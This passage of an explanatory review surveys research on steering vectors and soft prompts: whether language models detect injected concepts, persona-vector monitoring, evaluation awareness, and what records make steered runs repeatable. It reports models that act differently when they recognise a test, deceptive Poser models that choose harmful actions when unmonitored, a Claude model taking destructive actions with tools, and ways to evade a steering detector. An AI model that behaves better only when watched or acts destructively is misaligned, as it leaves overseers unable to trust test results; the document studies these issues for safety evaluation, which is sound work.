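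Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, in about 20% of trials. No production model claimed an injection in 100 control trials, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would also produce none 13% of the time. Success peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths 2 and 4. With weaker vectors the model usually denied an injection, and with stronger ones it wrote about the concept without reporting the injection. Detection depends on the vector's direction as well as its length, since Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

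Naming the concept is the weaker part of this evidence, since any effective steering vector makes its concept more likely to appear. The model's claim that a concept was injected is harder to explain this way, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious link to the idea of injection. The vector might still make the model say yes so that it can then mention bread. Lindsey tested this possibility by inviting the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

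### Does the vector just make "yes" more likely?

Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a general shift towards "yes". Suppose the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is $-2$ for the injection question and $-8$ for an unrelated one. If a vector adds 3 to both differences, only the answer to the injection question changes to "yes".

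*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore compares the shifts themselves:

$$\Delta = \big[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{No})\big]_{\text{injected}}-\big[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{No})\big]_{\text{baseline}}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" fully explained the shift on the injection question. The paper notes that much larger models may behave differently.

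In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two larger open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model claimed one in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Injection lowered the odds of "yes" on simple factual questions, which rules out a general shift towards "yes" in these models.

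Questions that resembled the experiment gave less reassuring results. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. At layers where it didn't, a strong vector still made it claim in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those layers, it said yes more often to the question about its own injection, so a bias toward answering yes to this kind of prompt explains some but not all of the reports there.

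Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Switching the vector off at the end of the prompt hardly changed how often Qwen reported an injection, but at later layers it sharply reduced mentions of the right concept. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to come from steering that continues while Qwen answers.

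### Finding the injected position

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace yes-or-no questions with a multiple-choice test. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they add a concept vector to one of them or to none. The model must give the label of the changed token or answer "none". They score only the first output token, so the model can't use its own answer as evidence. The table averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

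| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time, and a bias towards reporting an injection wouldn't help a model choose the right position. Accuracy was below 10% with random vectors of the same length, and it was also low when the researchers wrote the concept word in the text instead of injecting its vector. But the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for typical concepts. Llama's rate of false alarms also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

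Two groups of attention heads contribute to these answers. About 3% to 4% of each model's heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers redirected those heads' attention to another candidate, that candidate became the most common answer.

### Steering or any unusual input?

A model could pass all these tests by detecting that something is odd, without representing that someone has changed its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than a vector, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

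Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own state. A program could detect steering without doing this, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length. Zou and colleagues accept a weaker standard, under which detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the model's report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it.

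Models don't report an injection in response to just any oddity, however. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's previous turn with an out-of-place word such as "Bread", neither model claimed an injection unless there was one. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over its tokens, so they didn't mistake the vector for text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) includes a similar check in its test of models that process images. A trial counts fully only if the model names the concept as an injected thought and not as the object it sees.

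### The circuit in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how injecting a concept into Gemma 3 27B leads the model to report an injection. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection in about 39% of these trials, and never when nothing had been injected.

To find the components responsible, the researchers used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce what an MLP computes. They found "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 that promote the answer "No". The most important one, at layer 45, is most active without steering and becomes less active as the vector gets stronger, whether they add the vector or subtract it.

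"Evidence carrier" features produce this pattern. Each becomes more active when steering moves the activation in a particular direction, and reduces the gate's activity. Suppose a vector moves the activation by $x$ along some direction, one carrier has activity $\max(0,x)$, another has $\max(0,-x)$, and the gate's activity is 10 minus their sum. The gate's activity is then 10 without steering and 4 when $x$ is 6 or $-6$.

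The path from injection to report starts with features related to the concept, such as food features for "bread", and features that respond to many concepts. These feed the evidence carriers, which are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. The carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No". The researchers tested the path by changing parts of it.

| Change to the model | Detection before | Detection after |
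|---|---|---|
| Replace the layer-45 MLP's output with its unsteered average | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Reset the main gates to their unsteered values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' steered values into an unsteered run | 0% | up to 25.1% |

The evidence for the gates is stronger than for the carriers. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity, but there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. Zou and colleagues also point out that transcoders only approximate the model's computation. Removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection, whereas attention heads mattered in Zou and colleagues' task. That task probably relies more on attention because the model has to carry information from one of ten positions to the end of the prompt.

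Several results count against the idea that steering simply pushes the model towards answering "yes". Removing the 200 features that most promote "Yes" did not meaningfully change detection. Macar and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors for concepts the model often detected and those for concepts it rarely detected. If detection depended only on the direction of this difference, swapping the two groups' components along it should swap their detection rates. For the often-detected concepts, this swap lowered detection from 66% to 39%, but swapping the rest of the vectors instead lowered it almost as much, to 44%.

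Researchers also steered the model with the difference between two concept vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. If a vector pushes the model towards "yes" along a single direction, reversing it should push the model towards "no". For 23% of pairs of often-detected concepts, the model reported an injection in both directions. These tests rule out a single "yes" direction as the explanation, but not every nonlinear bias.

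Most of a model's ability to detect steering comes from training after the initial text-prediction stage. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the OLMo 32B model, false alarms fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Prompts and vectors that increase detection

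The same training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusal from Gemma, its detection rate at a lower steering strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

The researchers then trained a bias vector, a constant vector added to one MLP's output, on examples covering 400 concepts. The examples taught the model to name an injected concept, or to deny an injection when there was none. On 100 new concepts, the best bias vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points, without any false alarms. A vector that made the model say yes regardless of injection would have produced false alarms. With the bias vector in place, the main gate was already suppressed and later features mattered more.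 The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively when there is an injection to report, and doesn't create a new mechanism.

A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into only the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied the injection, although the logit lens showed signs of detection in its middle layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

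### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report and name injected concepts. The training included unsteered prompts, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven gave false alarms on unsteered prompts.

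The trained Gemma 2 9B correctly denied an injection for 94% of random vectors of the same length, so it wasn't responding to length alone. It named the right concept in 89% of trials where the prompt suggested a different one. But it detected only vectors similar to the difference-in-means vectors it was trained on.

| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to difference in means | Detection |
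|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

An operator could therefore evade this detector by using a different method to make the vector. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses this kind of trained detection to check that its measurements can register a real effect.

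Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and detection training made every one of them easier to steer. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers that matched the chosen wrong one rose from 14% to 40%. Part of the increase arose because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as a match. Detection training also lowered Gemma's score on school maths from 83% to 13%, and made Qwen comply with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% before.

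### Corrections in mid-answer

Some models return to the question while the vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them with unrelated autoencoder features. Asked about probability while a feature for body positions was active, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started a better answer. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of answers, while the other models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted an answer in 7,892 unsteered trials.

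The model may have restarted because it read its own off-topic text. To check, the researchers gave the beginnings of these answers to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. The text alone is enough to explain the restarts, so they are not evidence that the model detected the vector.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a 100-point relevance scale, steered answers scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before them and 30.4 after on-topic text of the same length as the correction. The model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they selected these 447 cases because the answer had improved, so the comparison favours the model's own corrections.

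Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the share of answers with restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features didn't. Instructing the model to get back on track if it went off topic raised the share to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

### Soft prompts

No comparable detection test appears to exist for soft prompts. The closest is in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, which asked a model that processes images to describe its learned vectors. The model treated each vector as the nearest ordinary token, usually the space that training had started from. This tests whether the model can say what the vectors mean, not whether it can detect them. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses soft prompts to disturb a model's reasoning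 and measures their effects on its answers and internal activity, but does not ask the model about them.

Researchers could test detection by asking the model whether its input contains anything besides ordinary tokens, and comparing its answers for trained vectors, random vectors and real words in the same positions. If the model answered "yes" equally often for trained and random vectors, it would be detecting unfamiliar input rather than the effect of the soft prompt. Researchers would also need to ask unrelated yes-or-no questions, because a soft prompt, like a steering vector, could make the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question.

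## What are implicit conditions used for in testing and training models?

Developers use steering vectors to monitor a model's character traits, to test how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and to check whether an internal direction causes a behaviour. Researchers can use soft prompts to estimate how much training it takes to bring out an ability. The steering and soft prompt settings don't appear in a transcript, so other people can repeat this work only if the operator records them separately.

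### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as flattery or caution. An operator can make one from a written description of the trait. The model answers the same questions twice, first with an instruction to show the trait and then with an instruction to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers.

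To monitor a trait, the operator measures how far the model's activations point along its vector. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses this method to measure a model's awareness of being in a test. It takes the activation $h_t$ at each of a prompt's $n$ tokens, projects it onto the vector $v$, and averages the results:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t^\top v.$$

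Suppose $v$ is $(0.6,0.8)$ and three tokens have the activations $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. Their dot products with $v$ are 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4, so the score, which is the average, is about 1.67. An average works well for a trait that affects a whole text but can hide a brief change. If one token out of 100 has a dot product of 10 and the rest have 0, the score is only 0.1.

To find the layer with the strongest signal, the paper measures how far each layer's accuracy in ranking the prompts is above or below chance. A vector that ranks 80% of pairs incorrectly counts as much as one that ranks 80% correctly. This is reasonable for finding a layer, but an operator who wants to monitor or steer the model also needs to know which direction means "test".

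Anthropic used persona vectors to study why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions while using software tools. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests), steering towards perfectionism, caution or an analytical manner made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. Among the emotion vectors, steering towards peaceful or relaxed states increased destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia reduced them.

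The activations in unsteered transcripts fitted this pattern, pointing further towards positive emotions and less towards rigour just before destructive actions. This makes the steering result more convincing, because strong steering can produce behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

Operators can also monitor activations during training. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card lists in its contents a section on doing this at large scale for reinforcement learning transcripts. If a trait's score rises from one stage of training to the next, developers can look for the training examples responsible.

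In principle, adding a persona vector during training could also prevent an unwanted trait from developing. Suppose the second entry of an activation represents flattery, and training on the examples would move it from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$. If the operator adds $(0,2)$ during training, the activation already matches the examples, so the weights don't need to change. When the operator removes the vector afterwards, the activation returns to $(1,0)$.

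The strength of the added vector matters, because adding $(0,3)$ would train the weights to compensate by $-1$ and leave the finished model at $(1,-1)$. The method could also block useful traits. For example, if the training examples teach both flattery and politeness, and the two share a direction, the model may learn neither. Real training changes many layers at once, so only an experiment can show how well the method works for a given trait.

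### Why developers steer against test awareness

Safety tests predict a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is in a test, might behave better in tests than with real users.

Developers can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one. Anthropic therefore also examines activations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder to put activations into words. In one simulated conversation, the model spent months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's output described the conversation as "a self-contained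 synthetic conversation being evaluated".

The model handled that conversation well. In other cases, it apparently recognised that it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request and complied anyway, perhaps because it thought nothing was at stake. So test awareness can make a model's behaviour look worse as well as better. These cases come mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

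*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped something the model did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A 43% rate could mean that the model often behaves better in tests, often behaves worse, or makes small changes that don't affect safety.

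Operators can use steering to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. They suppress the representation of being in a test, rerun the test, and compare the results. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness in activations and studies the effects of suppressing it. Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in a Mythos model than in recent earlier models.

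The effect in Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the model's system card, which reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The suppression had little effect on the results of Anthropic's other tests.

Anthropic had run a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of tests during the later stages of training, and sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation became active more often. Anthropic steered with these features and with vectors from contrasting phrases that called a scenario real or fictional. The model then mentioned tests less often, but some of the vectors also made it give misaligned answers more often.

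In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Developers therefore need to measure whether a model recognises tests separately from how much that recognition changes its behaviour.

### Does the steered model show how the unsteered one would act?

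If suppressing test awareness makes a model cooperate with misuse, the steered result may show how the model treats real users. Anthropic suggests another explanation for the Opus 4.6 result: the model may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, and it may also do this with real requests. In that case, steering would remove a safeguard that works in ordinary use.

A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by applying the same vector to real requests. Suppose steering raises the rate of harmful answers in tests from 2% to 6%. If the unsteered model gives harmful answers to 6% of comparable real requests, and steering leaves that rate unchanged, the steered test has predicted real behaviour. If the real rate is 2% and steering raises it to 6% as well, the vector has made the model more likely to give harmful answers in general. The developer could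 run this comparison on recorded requests without sending the steered answers to anyone.

The comparison should include random vectors of the same length, since these can also weaken refusal. It should also check whether the model still recognises the test. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but could leave its unspoken awareness of them largely unchanged. A vector that only stops the model from mentioning a test would make the transcript look more like real use without making the test more realistic.

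Researchers can test steering on models whose hidden behaviour they already know, such as the deceptive models in Poser. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a vector optimized on a single prompt made one such model choose harmful actions on nearly all the prompts where it had behaved well. Steering can therefore reveal behaviour that a model normally shows only when unmonitored.

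But the steered model didn't fully match the unmonitored one. On prompts where the model already made harmful choices, adding the same vector switched 15.9% of those choices to harmless ones. The experiment also covered only one of Poser's deceptive models. Poser includes models that always choose the harmless action, and if the vector made one of these choose harmful actions too, it would be creating the behaviour rather than revealing it. This is a realistic concern because Cao and colleagues' vectors produced harmful answers in models that originally refused almost every harmful request.

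A steered test is useful if it predicts a model's behaviour on real requests. Developers can check the prediction only on models or requests for which they know the unsteered answer. Requiring internal states to match exactly isn't a useful standard, because steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces.

### Steering as a causal check

Steering can also test explanations of behaviour that researchers first notice in text. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 300 ordinary requests and a version of each with added written pressure. The models differed in how they declined. When a prompt pushed GPT-5 to reveal its reasoning, it withheld the reasoning but still gave the answer in 99 of 100 cases. None of the other five models did this in any of their 500 cases.

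Jalal-Kamali looked for an internal cause by studying a different behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, whose public weights matched the version in the comparison. Each of the 100 requests had a slightly inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Without added pressure, Llama answered 58 of them substantively and avoided answering the other 42, typically by asking for clarification.

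A linear probe on Llama's activations just before the answer predicted with 87% accuracy which would happen, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of probe reached 72% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't written any of the answers. So some of what the probe detects is probably ambiguity in the request, which any capable model might represent.

A probe can't show that the information affects the answer, so Jalal-Kamali then used steering. The steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on requests that led to clarification and on those that didn't. Jalal-Kamali computed it from half of the requests, scaled it to length one, and added it at layer 40 of 80, at every token, while the model answered the other 50 requests.

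| Steering coefficient | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that ask for clarification (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

The median activation at that layer has a length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes were about as long as a typical activation. The answers stayed fluent and on topic even at these strengths. Equally long pushes in opposite directions had opposite effects, so length alone can't explain the results.

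The next test removed the direction from the activations at all 80 layers, because later layers could have written it back if it had been removed only at layer 40. Requests for clarification fell from 21 of 50 to 9. When the two halves of the data swapped roles, requests fell from 23 of 50 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 requests, almost the same as without intervention.

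Removing a random direction may be a weaker control than it seems, because it probably changes the activation less than removing the fitted direction does. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length on average, and the fitted direction probably accounts for more. Removing the random direction did change the wording of most answers, but a stricter control would remove an unrelated direction along which the activations have components as large as those along the fitted direction.

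These results are good evidence that the direction helps cause Llama to ask for clarification. The direction might represent a decision to ask or a judgement that the user's request is unclear, since either would lead the model to ask. Having the steered model rate how clear each request is could help distinguish the two. The experiment doesn't explain why GPT-5 withholds its reasoning, since researchers outside OpenAI can't steer that model.

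### Soft prompts as measuring tools

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the written prompt doesn't bring the ability out. A soft prompt can help distinguish these cases because it leaves the weights unchanged. If a few trained vectors are enough for the model to succeed on new questions, the frozen model was already close to having the ability. The vector count from *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* could measure how close it was.

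Zhang and colleagues compared short and long mathematics prompts for a different purpose, but a developer could make a similar comparison for a dangerous ability and report the smallest prompt that reaches a chosen score. If a prompt of two vectors were enough, the developer would have little reason to rely on the model's poor performance with ordinary prompts.

The number of vectors used is an upper bound on the number needed, since a better training run might need fewer. Failure is harder to interpret, because poor starting values can make a prompt perform worse, as they did with Cartridges. Counts from different models are also hard to compare, because a vector in a wider model contains more numbers.

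A large enough soft prompt could itself supply the ability being tested, as Cartridges do when they store a textbook. Training the same number of vectors on a model with random weights can show how much the prompt contributes by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, it contributed very little.

### Two runs with the same transcript

In the random-direction test, Llama sometimes produced identical text under different internal conditions. The model always chose its most probable next token, so chance didn't affect the answers. In the first half of the experiment, removing a random direction at every layer changed 42 of 50 answers and left the other eight identical to the unmodified model's. The records of both runs for those eight requests are below.

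| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Same text | Same text |
| Answer | Same text | Same text |
| Internal change | None | One random direction removed at all 80 layers |

Nobody could tell from the text which run used the modified model. The change could still affect later answers, because it altered the answers to most of the other requests. Someone who assumed that both conversations came from the unmodified model could wrongly expect them to continue the same way.

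This problem can also affect ordinary users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would, without telling users, alter their queries and steer the model to avoid helping them develop frontier AI models. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic changed this policy within 48 hours after strong criticism. Anthropic now visibly sends such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models notes that a previous version described the original safeguards.

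Under the original policy, a user who received a poor answer couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had steered it. A researcher testing the model's skills could also have mistaken the effect of steering for a lack of ability. A notice that steering was active would have prevented this confusion, even if Anthropic hadn't published the vector.

### What a record needs

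To repeat a run, another operator needs the visible text and the implicit condition. The requirements differ slightly between steering vectors and soft prompts.

| Information | Steering vector | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Learned or computed numbers | Every entry of the vector, after any scaling | The complete matrix, one row per vector |
| Place in the model | Layer, and the point within that layer | Position in the input, such as before the question in the system message |
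| Tokens affected | Prompt tokens, answer tokens or both | Number of vectors, their order, and any limits on which tokens attend to them |
| Strength and operation | Coefficient, and whether the operator adds, clamps or projects | Any scaling of the vectors |
| Model | Exact weights, numerical precision and software | The same, plus the tokeniser and chat format |
| Generation | Full prompt, sampling settings and random seed | The same |

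A description of how someone made a vector can't replace the vector's values. Jalal-Kamali processed two halves of the data in the same way and got vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.82, which had similar effects but weren't the same intervention. For soft prompts, a list of the nearest words would be even less useful, because it can miss nearly everything that training changed.

Steering vectors and soft prompts take little storage. At 16 bits per number, Llama's 8,192-entry vector takes 16 kilobytes, and the 256-vector GPT-OSS prompt takes about 1.5 megabytes. An operator who can't publish the vector or prompt could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Auditors with access to the file could then confirm that it was the one used.

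The exact model version is easy to overlook. Jalal-Kamali collected the original answers from a hosted version of Llama but ran the steering experiments on a local copy. Without steering, 48 of 50 local answers received the same label as the hosted ones. That was close enough for this study, but answers with the same label could still differ in wording. The activations that Anthropic put into words for the Mythos 5.1 card came from an early snapshot of the model. A vector made from it might have a different effect on the released version, so a record that gives only the name "Mythos 5.1" would be incomplete.
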